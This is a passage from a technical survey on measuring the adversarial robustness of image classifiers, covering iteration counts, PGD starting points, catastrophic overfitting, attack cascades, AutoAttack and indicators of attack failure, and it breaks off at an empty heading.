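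On CIFAR-10 with standard neurons, SA-PGD did no better than APGD until it had the better surrogate. A surrogate with one fixed sharpness, chosen by search, raised SA-PGD's success rate from 75.11 to 84.04 percent, so about two thirds of the total gain did not require adaptation. Wang and colleagues also tuned their adaptive method by search, which gives it an advantage over untuned rivals. The adversarial examples it finds are still valid, so the tuning does not undermine the lower accuracy figures.

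Which surrogate works best may also depend on how long the attack runs. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a surrogate that adapts to the membrane potentials. In its original evaluation, with 10 iterations of PGD, this surrogate was stronger than the training surrogate. With 100 iterations of APGD on the CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues found that the training surrogate was stronger, with a success rate of 75.38 percent against 69.31 percent for the adaptive one. They suggest that the adaptive surrogate did better in the earlier test because it raised the loss faster in the first few steps. Even with their own surrogate, the success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations.

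## When the attack is given too few iterations

If an attack is still fooling the model on more images when it stops, the measured accuracy depends on the number of iterations. This affects ordinary networks as well as spiking ones. Lee and Chandrakasan found an ordinary image classifier that kept about 7 percent accuracy after five iterations of PGD and almost none after 100.

### Why a short attack favours some networks

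If the gradient were the same everywhere in the $\varepsilon$-ball, one step of length $\varepsilon$ would reach the same point as $n$ steps of length $\varepsilon/n$, and iterating would gain nothing. Iteration helps because the gradient changes along the way. For a step of length $\alpha$ in a unit direction $v$,

$$\ell(x + \alpha v) \approx \ell(x) + \alpha\, g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v$$

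where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A gradient step ignores the last term. If $|v^\top H v|$ never exceeds some curvature $\kappa$, then $n$ steps of length $\varepsilon/n$ ignore at most

$$n \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\Big)^2 = \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon^2}{2n}$$

If the loss has ten times the curvature, the attack needs ten times as many steps for the same bound on the error. Two networks can have very different accuracies under a five-step attack even if both have an adversarial example for every image. The training method that produces the more curved loss will usually seem more robust.

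The steps must also be long enough for the attack to cross the ball. From a random start near one side, it may have to travel almost $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers on tabular data, describes PGD runs that were weaker than FGSM because the steps were too short. Ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, but the budget went up to 0.30. PGD overtook FGSM once the step size reached about 0.05. The study calls the problem specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

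### Weight decay that increases during training

Lee and Chandrakasan's main example is a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10. Its weight decay started at $10^{-4}$ and grew tenfold every 40 epochs, reaching $10^{-2}$ for the last 20 of the 100 epochs. Their usual setting was a constant $5 \times 10^{-4}$. They raised the weight decay gradually because training often failed to make progress when the weight decay was large from the start.

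The table compares this network with an unregularised one at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. "Corrected PGD" uses the corrections for near-zero loss and switching.

| Attack | Back-propagations per run | No regularisation | Increasing weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, five random starts | 9 | 21.47 | 2.79 |
| Corrected PGD | 5 | 0.12 | 7.11 |
| Corrected PGD | 100 | – | below 0.1 |

Plain PGD gives the unregularised network by far the highest adversarial accuracy, mostly because its loss is near zero. With that corrected, the network with increasing weight decay leads by 7 points after five iterations, but the lead is gone after 100. That network still classified 711 of 10,000 test images correctly after five iterations and fewer than 10 after 100, so at least 7 of its 7.11 points were overestimation. An evaluator who stopped at five iterations could have concluded that heavy weight decay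 is a defence that takes little computation.

FGSM, which stops after one step, is even more misleading. This network's accuracy under FGSM fell only from 56.10 to 50.48 percent as the $L_2$ budget grew from 0.3 to 1.0. Under plain PGD with nine iterations, it fell from 9.21 to 0.92 percent over the same range. Athalye and colleagues list a success rate that barely changes with the budget as a warning sign of masking.

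Lee and Chandrakasan describe such networks as less amenable to first-order approximation but leave open why excessive weight decay has this effect. Curvature may not be the whole explanation. Heavy weight decay also shrinks the logits, which makes the class probabilities more even. Much of the gradient of the loss towards the runner-up then serves to raise the runner-up above other wrong classes, which does not help it overtake the correct class. Repeating the experiment with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, which involves only the two leading classes, would help separate the two explanations.

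### PGD + Eigen

The simple remedy is to run PGD for longer. Lee and Chandrakasan also tried to strengthen the attack when few back-propagations are used, by choosing a better starting point than a random one. They had noticed that the loss and the gradient grew more at each iteration after a successful random start than after an unsuccessful one, which suggested starting where the gradient changes quickly.

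The gradient changes fastest along the Hessian's principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling the result to length one, because each multiplication stretches the vector most along that eigenvector. PGD + Eigen does this once:

$$u = \frac{H d}{\|H d\|_2}, \qquad H d \approx \frac{g(x + \delta d) - g(x)}{\delta}$$

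Here $d$ is a random unit vector, $\delta$ is a small distance and $g(\cdot)$ is the gradient of the loss at the given point. The finite difference on the right avoids computing $H$. It needs two back-propagations, one at $x$ and one at $x + \delta d$.

For an $L_2$ budget, PGD then starts from $x + \varepsilon u$. For $L_\infty$, the attack multiplies $u$ by $\varepsilon\sqrt{D/\pi}$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values, and clips each entry to $\pm\varepsilon$. This scaling gives the entries a root-mean-square size of about $0.56\,\varepsilon$ before clipping.

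One multiplication would normally be a poor approximation in 3,072 dimensions, but ReLU networks are a favourable case. As long as no unit switches, the logits are linear in the pixels, and the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

$$H = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, J$$

where $J$ contains the gradients of the logits and $p$ the class probabilities. With ten classes this matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. A single multiplication therefore removes every part of $d$ outside those nine directions.

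By the same formula, if only the correct class and the runner-up have any real probability, just one direction remains, and $u$ is the gradient of $z_s - z_t$ with a random sign. Half of all starts then move the image away from the decision boundary. The attacker could fix this by reversing $u$ whenever $g^\top u$ is negative, which needs no extra back-propagation because $g(x)$ is already available. But the start would then be an ordinary $L_2$ FGSM step, which needs one back-propagation instead of two. Any advantage Eigen has over that simpler start would have to come from other classes or from units that switch between $x$ and $x + \delta d$. Lee and Chandrakasan compared Eigen with random starts, so their results do not show whether it has such an advantage.

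This starting point can also fail when the loss is near zero. At a margin of 18.73, the entries of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$ are around $7 \times 10^{-9}$. Using the runner-up as the label does not enlarge them, because the matrix doesn't depend on the label. In single precision, the two gradients would be almost indistinguishable unless a unit switched. Dividing the logits by a constant would help, because it makes the probabilities less extreme.

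### PGD + BFGS

The second starting point imitates Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. BFGS, a standard quasi-Newton method, estimates that inverse from changes in the gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan use a single update that begins with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Delta_g = g(x + d) - g(x)$$

$$H^{-1} \approx \Big(I - \frac{d\,\Delta_g^\top}{\Delta_g^\top d}\Big)\Big(I - \frac{\Delta_g\, d^\top}{\Delta_g^\top d}\Big) + \frac{d\,d^\top}{\Delta_g^\top d}$$

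This time $d$ is a random vector of small length $\delta$. The attack starts PGD at distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $H^{-1} g(x)$, without the line search that normally sets the step length. This again takes two extra back-propagations, at $x$ and at $x + d$.

The update makes sense only when $\Delta_g^\top d$ is positive. With ordinary cross-entropy, if no units switch, this product cannot be negative, apart from rounding error, because the Hessian above has no negative eigenvalues. If units switch, the product can be negative, and the start may then lower the loss.

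Lee and Chandrakasan computed the whole inverse and warned that its memory use might force smaller batches. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries (3,072 × 3,072). In single precision, that takes 37.7 megabytes per image, or 4.8 gigabytes for a batch of 128. A TinyImageNet image has 12,288 pixel values, so its matrix would take 604 megabytes, or 77 gigabytes for a batch of 128.

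None of this memory is necessary, because the attack uses the matrix only once, to multiply $g$. Expanding the product gives

$$a = \frac{d^\top g}{\Delta_g^\top d}, \qquad v = g - a\,\Delta_g, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta_g^\top v}{\Delta_g^\top d}, \qquad H^{-1} g = v + (a - b)\,d$$

A two-pixel example confirms it. Take $d = (1, 0)$, $\Delta_g = (2, 1)$ and $g = (1, 3)$. The full matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

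and multiplying it by $g$ gives $(-0.75,\, 2.5)$. The short form has $a = 0.5$, $v = (0,\, 2.5)$ and $b = 1.25$, which leads to the same vector. For CIFAR-10, the three vectors $g$, $\Delta_g$ and $d$ take about 37 kilobytes per image, roughly a thousandth of the space for the matrix. Limited-memory BFGS, a common optimisation method, relies on the same rearrangement. With it, PGD + BFGS needs hardly more memory than PGD + Eigen.

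### Comparison at equal cost

With five back-propagations in total, plain starts leave five for PGD's iterations, and the two new starts leave three. On the network with increasing weight decay, the results at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 were:

| Start | Back-propagations for the start | PGD iterations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 5 | 7.11 |
| Eigen | 2 | 3 | 4.82 |
| BFGS | 2 | 3 | 3.60 |

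Both starts reduced the overestimation more than the two iterations they replaced. Eigen removed about a third of it and BFGS about half, but 100 iterations from a random start removed almost all of it. The comparison covers one network and one budget, so BFGS may not outperform Eigen on other networks or at other budgets.

BFGS's measured gain presumably depends on additional classes or on switching, because the two-class simplification cannot explain it. With two classes, $\Delta_g$ is parallel to $g$. BFGS maps $\Delta_g$ to $d$ by construction, so its start would be the random direction $d$, reversed if necessary to raise the loss.

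Running the attack for longer also adds limited computation, because only the survivors need more iterations. The network correctly labels 9,152 clean test images, so five iterations on each take at most 45,760 back-propagations. Attacking the 711 survivors again with 100 iterations adds at most 71,100. The total is about two and a half times that of the short attack, and lower if some images break early. A special starting point is mainly useful when even this takes too much computation, for instance when an evaluator has to test hundreds of large networks.

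### Random restarts and diversified starts

Restarts help when success depends on the starting point. If one run breaks a vulnerable image with probability $q$, then $k$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1 - q)^k$. At $q = 0.2$, all five runs miss it about a third of the time when $k = 5$. When every run is too short to reach an adversarial example, $q$ is close to zero and restarts achieve little. An evaluator with a fixed compute budget therefore has to balance the number of runs against their length.

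Even so, an extra random start can help more than a correction, as it did for R-FGSM at 4/255 when the correction divided the logits.

Output-diversified initialisation looks for starts that differ in the network's outputs. It draws a random weight for each class, collects the weights in a vector $w$, and moves the image for a few steps along

$$\nabla_x \big(w^\top z(x)\big)$$

before the main attack begins. Random pixel noise often barely changes the logits, whereas this start pushes them in a different combination each time. Each step costs one back-propagation. Because the gradient comes directly from the logits, confidence does not make it vanish as it does with cross-entropy. But a random $w$ raises the correct class's logit about as often as it lowers it, so the method needs several restarts and suits a budget of hundreds of back-propagations better than one of five.

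Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the first part of the attack to find a starting point. Their loss is the probability of the runner-up class minus that of the correct class. In the untargeted comparison, the first 25 of 100 steps use only one of these two terms, and the remaining steps use the difference. If the attack restarts, the first stage alternates between the terms. In each stage, the step size falls along a cosine curve from $2\varepsilon$ to nearly zero, so the attack can cross the whole ball early and make small adjustments later.

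The attack was designed and tested on adversarially trained models. On a very confident network, the attack's probability-based loss would have a vanishing gradient, as cross-entropy does. Another attack is based on the conjugate gradient method, which combines successive gradients into a better direction. Like BFGS, it uses changes in the gradient, but it gets them from gradients that the attack has to compute anyway.

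### Adaptive step sizes

An attack with a fixed step size overshoots near a maximum of the loss if the steps are long, and takes many iterations to get there if they are short. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) instead adjusts the step size during the run. As *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) restates the rule, the first step size is $2\varepsilon$ and each update includes momentum. At checkpoints, which become more frequent towards the end of the run, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

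APGD does not make up for a very small budget, because five iterations give it hardly any progress to review. Its advantage was also modest at 100 iterations in Croce and Hein's comparison, where it lowered average accuracy under cross-entropy by less than a percentage point.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, dispute APGD's advantage over fixed-step PGD. On seven robust CIFAR models, they compared APGD, using five starts of 100 iterations each, with a single fixed-step PGD run of up to 500 iterations. On four models, accuracy was 7 to 12 points higher under APGD than under PGD, which means APGD was the weaker attack. On the other three, the two attacks were within about 1.3 points of each other, and APGD was stronger on two.

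This is weak evidence against adaptive steps in general. The gap was 11 points on some models and almost nothing on others, which could well come from how the untuned APGD code interacted with particular models. An evaluator can run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

### Stopping when PGD repeats itself

Doldo and colleagues also found a way to avoid useless iterations. With an $L_\infty$ budget and a fixed step size, PGD often returns to a perturbation it has already visited, typically by jumping back and forth between two points on the surface of the ball. Because the attack has no momentum and no randomness after its start, it then repeats the same sequence forever. Their version stores a hash of every perturbation and stops when one recurs.

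The test of early stopping used twelve robust models from RobustBench, with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and a limit of 1,000 iterations per image. Accuracy was identical with and without early stopping. Early stopping reduced the number of iterations by 42 to 92 percent on the ImageNet models and by up to 96 percent on the CIFAR models. On two CIFAR-100 models the reduction was below 2 percent, because most of the surviving images never entered a cycle.

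Once the attack on an image enters a cycle, more iterations of the same run cannot succeed, so cycle detection also shows which surviving images a longer run might still break. For the two CIFAR-100 models with few cycles, doubling the limit from 500 to 1,000 iterations lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

An image is not necessarily robust because the attack cycles on it, since another start, loss or step size may still succeed. On the CIFAR-100 models, accuracy measured with PGD was up to 7 points higher than with RobustBench's stronger set of attacks. More iterations would have closed almost none of that gap. Restarting from a new random point after each cycle lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR models.

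The method suits $L_\infty$ attacks because sign steps of a fixed length keep returning to the same limited set of points. An $L_2$ step can point in any direction, so an exact repeat is much less likely. The case of increasing weight decay used an $L_2$ budget, so it would probably need a different test.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against iterations

A single accuracy figure does not show whether the attack had converged. A curve of accuracy against the number of iterations can show this, if the reader knows how the evaluator produced it. The evaluator can do one long run and record, at each step, the share of images that the model has classified correctly at every step so far. This curve never rises. APGD and cosine schedules adapt the step size to the total number of iterations, so they need a separate run for each point, and the resulting curve can rise slightly.

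In a plot of accuracy against iterations, the accuracy at the right-hand end matters most, along with whether the curve is still falling there. Lee and Chandrakasan used logarithmic scales on both axes, which keeps small accuracies visible. On a linear scale, a fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent looks flat, although the attack has broken nine tenths of the images that the network still classified correctly. The accuracy of their network with increasing weight decay fell from 7.11 percent to below 0.1 percent as the number of iterations grew twentyfold. Comparing this network with another at five iterations can be interesting, but it measures how quickly the attack works on each network rather than how robust each one is.

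The typical image can make a small number of iterations look sufficient. Among the images that Doldo and colleagues' attack broke, the median number of iterations was 2 or 3 on every model and the mean was below 8, but they note that some images take thousands. The median doesn't reflect these slow images, which determine how far the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy.

Loss curves are a poor substitute for accuracy curves. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of several small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The mean loss levelled off before the last step, which Durgule took as a sign of approximate convergence. But two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves although their accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before each image first changed label distinguished the networks more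 clearly. An average loss can also level off while a few images are still moving towards the decision boundary.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) plots both quantities against the number of steps, and separately checks that accuracy falls smoothly to zero as the budget grows. The second check matters because a flat curve can mean either that the attack has broken every image it can or that its gradients are useless. If a network had a zero gradient on most images, the curve would be flat from the first step, and its level would not measure robustness. An evaluator should therefore correct the loss first and then extend the run, for example by doubling the number of iterations on the surviving images until hardly any more break.

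### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also produce a network on which a one-step attack fails almost completely and an attack with slightly more steps always succeeds. This problem, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, happens in adversarial training with FGSM, a popular method because it takes far less computation than training with PGD. The network becomes more robust for a while. Then, often within a single epoch, its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and its accuracy under PGD collapses.

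In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied fast adversarial training to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero. Since robust accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under PGD, FGSM overstated it by the full 86.7 points. Choosing the epoch with the highest FGSM accuracy would therefore have selected a network with no robustness.

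They measured how much the gradient changes inside the ball by its alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\; \nabla_x \ell(x + \eta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation, uniform within the budget. An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way everywhere, and FGSM then finds the best perturbation for the loss. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image said almost nothing about the gradient a short distance away.

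Step length again matters a great deal. Adding a random step to FGSM training delays the collapse to larger budgets. Earlier work credited the variety of the perturbations, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random step also makes them shorter on average. A shorter step depends less on the gradient staying constant. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM training with early stopping reached 36.35 percent accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Shortening the step to 7/255, without any randomness, raised this to 45.35 percent, almost the same as the 45.60 percent with a random step.

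Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined the points between the original image and the end of the FGSM step. In a collapsed network, the full step often leaves the predicted label correct even though a shorter step in the same direction changes it, so FGSM misses these adversarial examples. Training only on full-length steps teaches the network to classify the endpoint correctly but leaves the points in between unprotected.

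They measured this distortion by taking the images classified correctly both before and after the full step, testing 100 points along the step, and counting the images misclassified at any of those points. In one run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, the same epoch that accuracy under PGD dropped. Between about epochs 45 and 72, the distortion disappeared and robustness returned. After that, the distortion came back and accuracy under PGD fell again, both permanently.

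The same test can check any FGSM result with little extra computation, because the attacker already has the direction and trying intermediate points takes only forward passes. It would be worth running on the network with increasing weight decay. In Lee and Chandrakasan's results, that network's accuracy under plain FGSM was 46.45 percent at 2/255 and 47.83 percent at 4/255. Apart from clipping at the limits of the pixel range, the smaller perturbation is the midpoint of the larger one, so at least 138 images would have been misclassified at the midpoint and classified correctly again at the end. However, the table gives identical figures for plain and corrected FGSM at 2/255, which suggests a copying error, so the accuracy would have to be measured again to find out whether this network has the same distortion.

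## Combining the corrections under an equal budget

One network can have near-zero loss, switching units and slow convergence at once, and no single correction breaks every vulnerable image. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore run the corrected attacks as a cascade, in which each stage attacks only the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

### The stages

The cascade starts with the test images that the network labels correctly without perturbation. It runs the plain attack on them, discards every image on which the attack succeeds, and passes the rest to the next stage. The images left after the last stage count towards adversarial accuracy.

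| Stage | FGSM and R-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain attack | Plain attack |
| 2 | Runner-up label | Eigen start |
| 3 | Substitute slopes for ReLU and max pooling | Runner-up label |
| 4 | Runner-up label and substitute slopes | Runner-up label and Eigen start |
| 5 | – | Runner-up label, Eigen start and substitute slopes |

Each PGD stage uses nine back-propagations. With an Eigen start, two are used to find the starting point and seven for iterations. Switching the three corrections on or off gives eight combinations, and the PGD cascade tries five of them. It uses the substitute slopes only in the last stage, so it never combines them with an ordinary random start.

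An image has to survive every stage because robustness is a claim about every perturbation in the $\varepsilon$-ball, and one adversarial example refutes it. If stage $k$ returns the perturbation $\delta_i^{(k)}$ for image $i$, the cascade measures

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : c(x_i + \delta_i^{(k)}) = t_i \text{ for every stage } k \,\}$$

This can't be higher than the accuracy under any single stage. Like any adversarial accuracy, it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many stages the evaluator adds. Averaging the stages' accuracies would usually give a looser bound.

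Reordering the stages doesn't change the final figure, apart from variation due to random starts. But it does change how much compute the evaluation uses and which correction is credited with breaking an image that several of them could break.

Running later stages only on survivors saves the most computation when the network is weak. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 without regularisation correctly labels 9,165 clean test images, and 2,190 of them survive plain FGSM at 4/255. Given the published accuracies, the four-stage cascade needs at most 13,623 back-propagations, about 1.5 per image instead of 4. An adversarially trained network of the same design loses few images at any stage, so the PGD cascade needs at least 37 of a possible 45 back-propagations per image if every run uses its full allowance.

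### Why the gains do not add up

On the unregularised WideResNet, FGSM at 4/255 leaves an accuracy of 21.90 percent. The runner-up label alone reduces this to 11.34 percent, and the substitute slopes alone reduce it to 15.87 percent. Using both reduces it to 5.94 percent.

The runner-up label breaks 1,056 of the 2,190 surviving images, and the substitute slopes break 603. Adding the two gives 1,659, but the cascade breaks only 1,596. At least 63 images must therefore be vulnerable to either correction alone, so the sum counts them twice.

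The true overlap is probably larger. If the two corrections succeeded independently, they would share about 291 images and leave an accuracy of 8.22 percent. The measured accuracy of 5.94 percent is well below that, which suggests that the attack succeeds on some images only when it uses both corrections.

The next table shows the accuracy of other networks under the plain attack and with both corrections, at 4/255 in $L_\infty$. The last two columns compare the sum of the separate FGSM gains with the combined gain, in percentage points.

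| Dataset | Network | FGSM | R-FGSM | PGD | Separate FGSM gains, added | Combined FGSM gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simple | 19.50 → 8.74 | 29.81 → 28.31 | 2.55 → 1.67 | 9.80 | 10.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simple-BN | 28.66 → 6.89 | 28.39 → 17.93 | 6.26 → 0.07 | 20.47 | 21.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 21.90 → 5.94 | 20.79 → 11.25 | 0.02 → 0 | 16.59 | 15.96 |
| SVHN | Simple-BN | 28.60 → 19.10 | 43.36 → 41.31 | 2.80 → 2.38 | 9.04 | 9.50 |
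| SVHN | WideResNet-28 | 49.74 → 34.30 | 58.22 → 55.05 | 4.06 → 3.69 | 14.33 | 15.44 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 | 11.32 → 7.44 | 20.16 → 16.86 | 7.94 → 4.22 | 3.90 | 3.88 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 4.16 → 3.06 | 11.68 → 11.00 | 0.64 → 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-50 | 19.78 → 2.88 | 23.40 → 10.02 | 2.02 → 0.36 | 17.96 | 16.90 |

On four of the eight networks, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the two separate gains. This can happen only if the combined attack breaks images that neither correction breaks alone. On the SVHN WideResNet-28, the excess is 1.11 points, or roughly 290 of the 26,032 test images. On these images, repairing only one of the two errors presumably still leaves the attack with a bad direction.

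A few of the TinyImageNet figures look odd. Under PGD, for example, VGG-11 has an accuracy of 4.22 percent with both corrections but 4.10 percent with the runner-up label alone. Adding a stage to a cascade cannot raise accuracy if everything else stays the same, so the two runs must have differed in their random starts or number of attempts.

The PGD figures in this table do not include Eigen starts. Lee and Chandrakasan's appendix gives results for the full five-stage cascade on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, and they are at most 0.09 points lower. A better starting point makes little difference on ordinary networks that plain PGD already breaks quickly.

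### Matching the number of attempts

An attack tends to succeed more often with several attempts than with one, so Lee and Chandrakasan match the cascade by giving the plain attack four random starts for R-FGSM and five for PGD. Each method can then use at most 4 back-propagations per image with R-FGSM and 45 with PGD.

Plain FGSM, which has no random start, still gets only one attempt against the cascade's four. On the Simple network, the corrections lowered accuracy under FGSM by 10.76 points, but lowered it by only 1.50 under R-FGSM, which had equal attempts. This difference can't be attributed to the extra attempts alone, because R-FGSM also takes a gradient step of half the length, which makes the effects of rounding and switching harder to compare. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet gives stronger evidence for the corrections, which lowered accuracy under R-FGSM by 9.54 points with equal attempts.

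A fairer baseline for FGSM would let the attacker try several step lengths along the same gradient, or spend the four back-propagations on four steps of PGD. The second option would probably make the FGSM cascade unnecessary as a measure of robustness. Plain PGD with its full allowance reduces the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's accuracy to 0.02 percent, compared with 5.94 percent for fully corrected FGSM. Corrected FGSM is more useful for finding out why a gradient fails.

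The R-FGSM baselines for the five CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks are higher in the appendix than in the main comparison. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the baseline is 23.78 percent in the appendix and 20.79 percent in the main comparison, although the corrected figure is 11.25 percent in both. The other four baselines differ by 0.97 to 2.09 points. The preprint does not explain the difference; fewer random starts would produce it, but the appendix specifies four. The lower baselines are safer to use because they make the corrections look less effective.

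Plain PGD with extra random starts sometimes reduces accuracy more than the cascade does. On the CIFAR-10 Simple network trained with orthonormal regularisation, a penalty that pushes each layer's weight matrix towards orthonormality, plain PGD with five starts reduced accuracy to 5.12 percent and the cascade reduced it to 5.21. On an SVHN Simple-BN network with weight decay, they reduced it to 4.57 and 4.64 percent. These gaps are tiny, only 9 images for CIFAR-10, and another set of random starts might reverse them. But they show that correcting for a problem the network doesn't have helps no more than another restart. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded would give at most 5.12 and 4.57 percent.

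Equal budgets also do not determine how to divide the plain attack's back-propagations between runs. Forty-five could go into one run of 45 iterations instead of five runs of nine. The single long run would probably be the stronger baseline for a network that PGD breaks slowly, such as the one with increasing weight decay, but Lee and Chandrakasan do not report that comparison.

### AutoAttack as a larger cascade

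AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year, follows the same principle with a much larger budget. It counts an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds. Running each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break gives the same figure with less computation.

Two of the attacks are versions of APGD, the variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of searching within a fixed budget, and also tries nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image by random search and uses only the network's outputs.

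The components cover Lee and Chandrakasan's three causes unevenly:

| Component | Budget per image | Near-zero loss | Switching | Too few iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 iterations | Still exposed | New gradient at every step | Longer run, adaptive steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 × 100 iterations | Loss ignores the scale of the logits | New gradient at every step | Longer runs, adaptive steps |
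| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 iterations | Uses gradients of the logits | New gradient at every step | Longer runs |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | Uses no gradient | Uses no gradient | Depends on the number of queries |

None of the gradient attacks replaces ReLU's slopes with smoother ones. They rely on taking short steps and recomputing the gradient at each step, which had already removed most of the effect of ReLU switching under PGD on ordinary networks.

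AutoAttack needs at least 1,900 back-propagations and 5,000 further forward passes for an image that withstands all its attacks. That is more than 40 times the back-propagations in the PGD cascade. The larger budget makes AutoAttack the better tool for a final figure, while the smaller cascade may be enough for comparing many ordinary networks. Lee and Chandrakasan did not run AutoAttack on their networks, so their results don't show how much the extra computation would have helped.

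Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. It gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

The results for each component show why the mixture matters. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48 percent, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. On another, FAB broke no images, leaving accuracy at the clean 79.28 percent, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44 percent. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, whereas each of the others fell behind by 59 points or more at least once.

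Two attacks that break a similar number of images can break different ones. On a third model, accuracy was 29.73 percent under targeted DLR and 29.10 percent under FAB, but 26.93 percent under the full AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein's argument for targeting several classes relies on a comparison with unequal budgets. They ran the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts and the targeted version on nine classes. At 100 iterations per run, the untargeted attack had 500 iterations and the targeted one had 900. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, by as much as 12.48 points. Four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gain that large, but they could matter for the many differences of between 1 and 3 points. On MNIST, the targeted version was weaker on six of nine models despite its larger budget.

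Later work has tried to replace Croce and Hein's manual choice of attacks with an automatic search. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) searches combinations of AutoAttack's four attacks for one with a high success rate and few iterations. Such a search can still only combine the attacks it is given.

### Indicators of a failing attack

A cascade can break more images without showing why the plain attack failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) proposes six automatic checks to find the reason. Each checks an individual image for one kind of failure and has a matching remedy.

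| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10 percent on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different, harmless point | Return the best point found |
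| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 iterations still account for at least 1 percent of the total improvement in the loss | More iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the substitute model used for the gradients but not the real one | Adapt the attack to the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

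The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a small random sample before running the attack, since a full run on useless gradients wastes computation. The evaluator checks the next three after the run, and repeats the attack on the affected images after each repair. If the attack still fails and no other indicator has triggered, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack, again on a sample.

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. An evaluator who tests only the returned image can then count the model as robust on an input even though the attack found an adversarial example earlier in the run.

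The checks only partly match Lee and Chandrakasan's three causes. A gradient that underflows to zero triggers the first indicator. But at a margin of 18.73, the average on the Simple network's failed images, single precision loses only the correct-class term. The gradient is then wrong but not zero, so the indicator stays off. When near-zero loss does trigger it, BPDA is the wrong remedy, and changing the loss would work better.

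No indicator is specific to switching. The check for unstable predictions samples points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001, whereas the switching that makes FGSM err occurs somewhere along a much longer step. The indicator for incomplete optimisation closely matches the third cause, but it uses a ten-iteration window and Lee and Chandrakasan's PGD runs last only nine iterations, so those runs would need a shorter window.

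Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences and used the indicators to repair the evaluations. They then tested six more image classifiers from a widely used benchmark and concluded that the robustness claims for them might be unreliable. They also tested two malware detectors and a network that spots keywords in audio. They warn that an evaluation may still be wrong even if no indicator triggers, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

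### Imbalanced gradients

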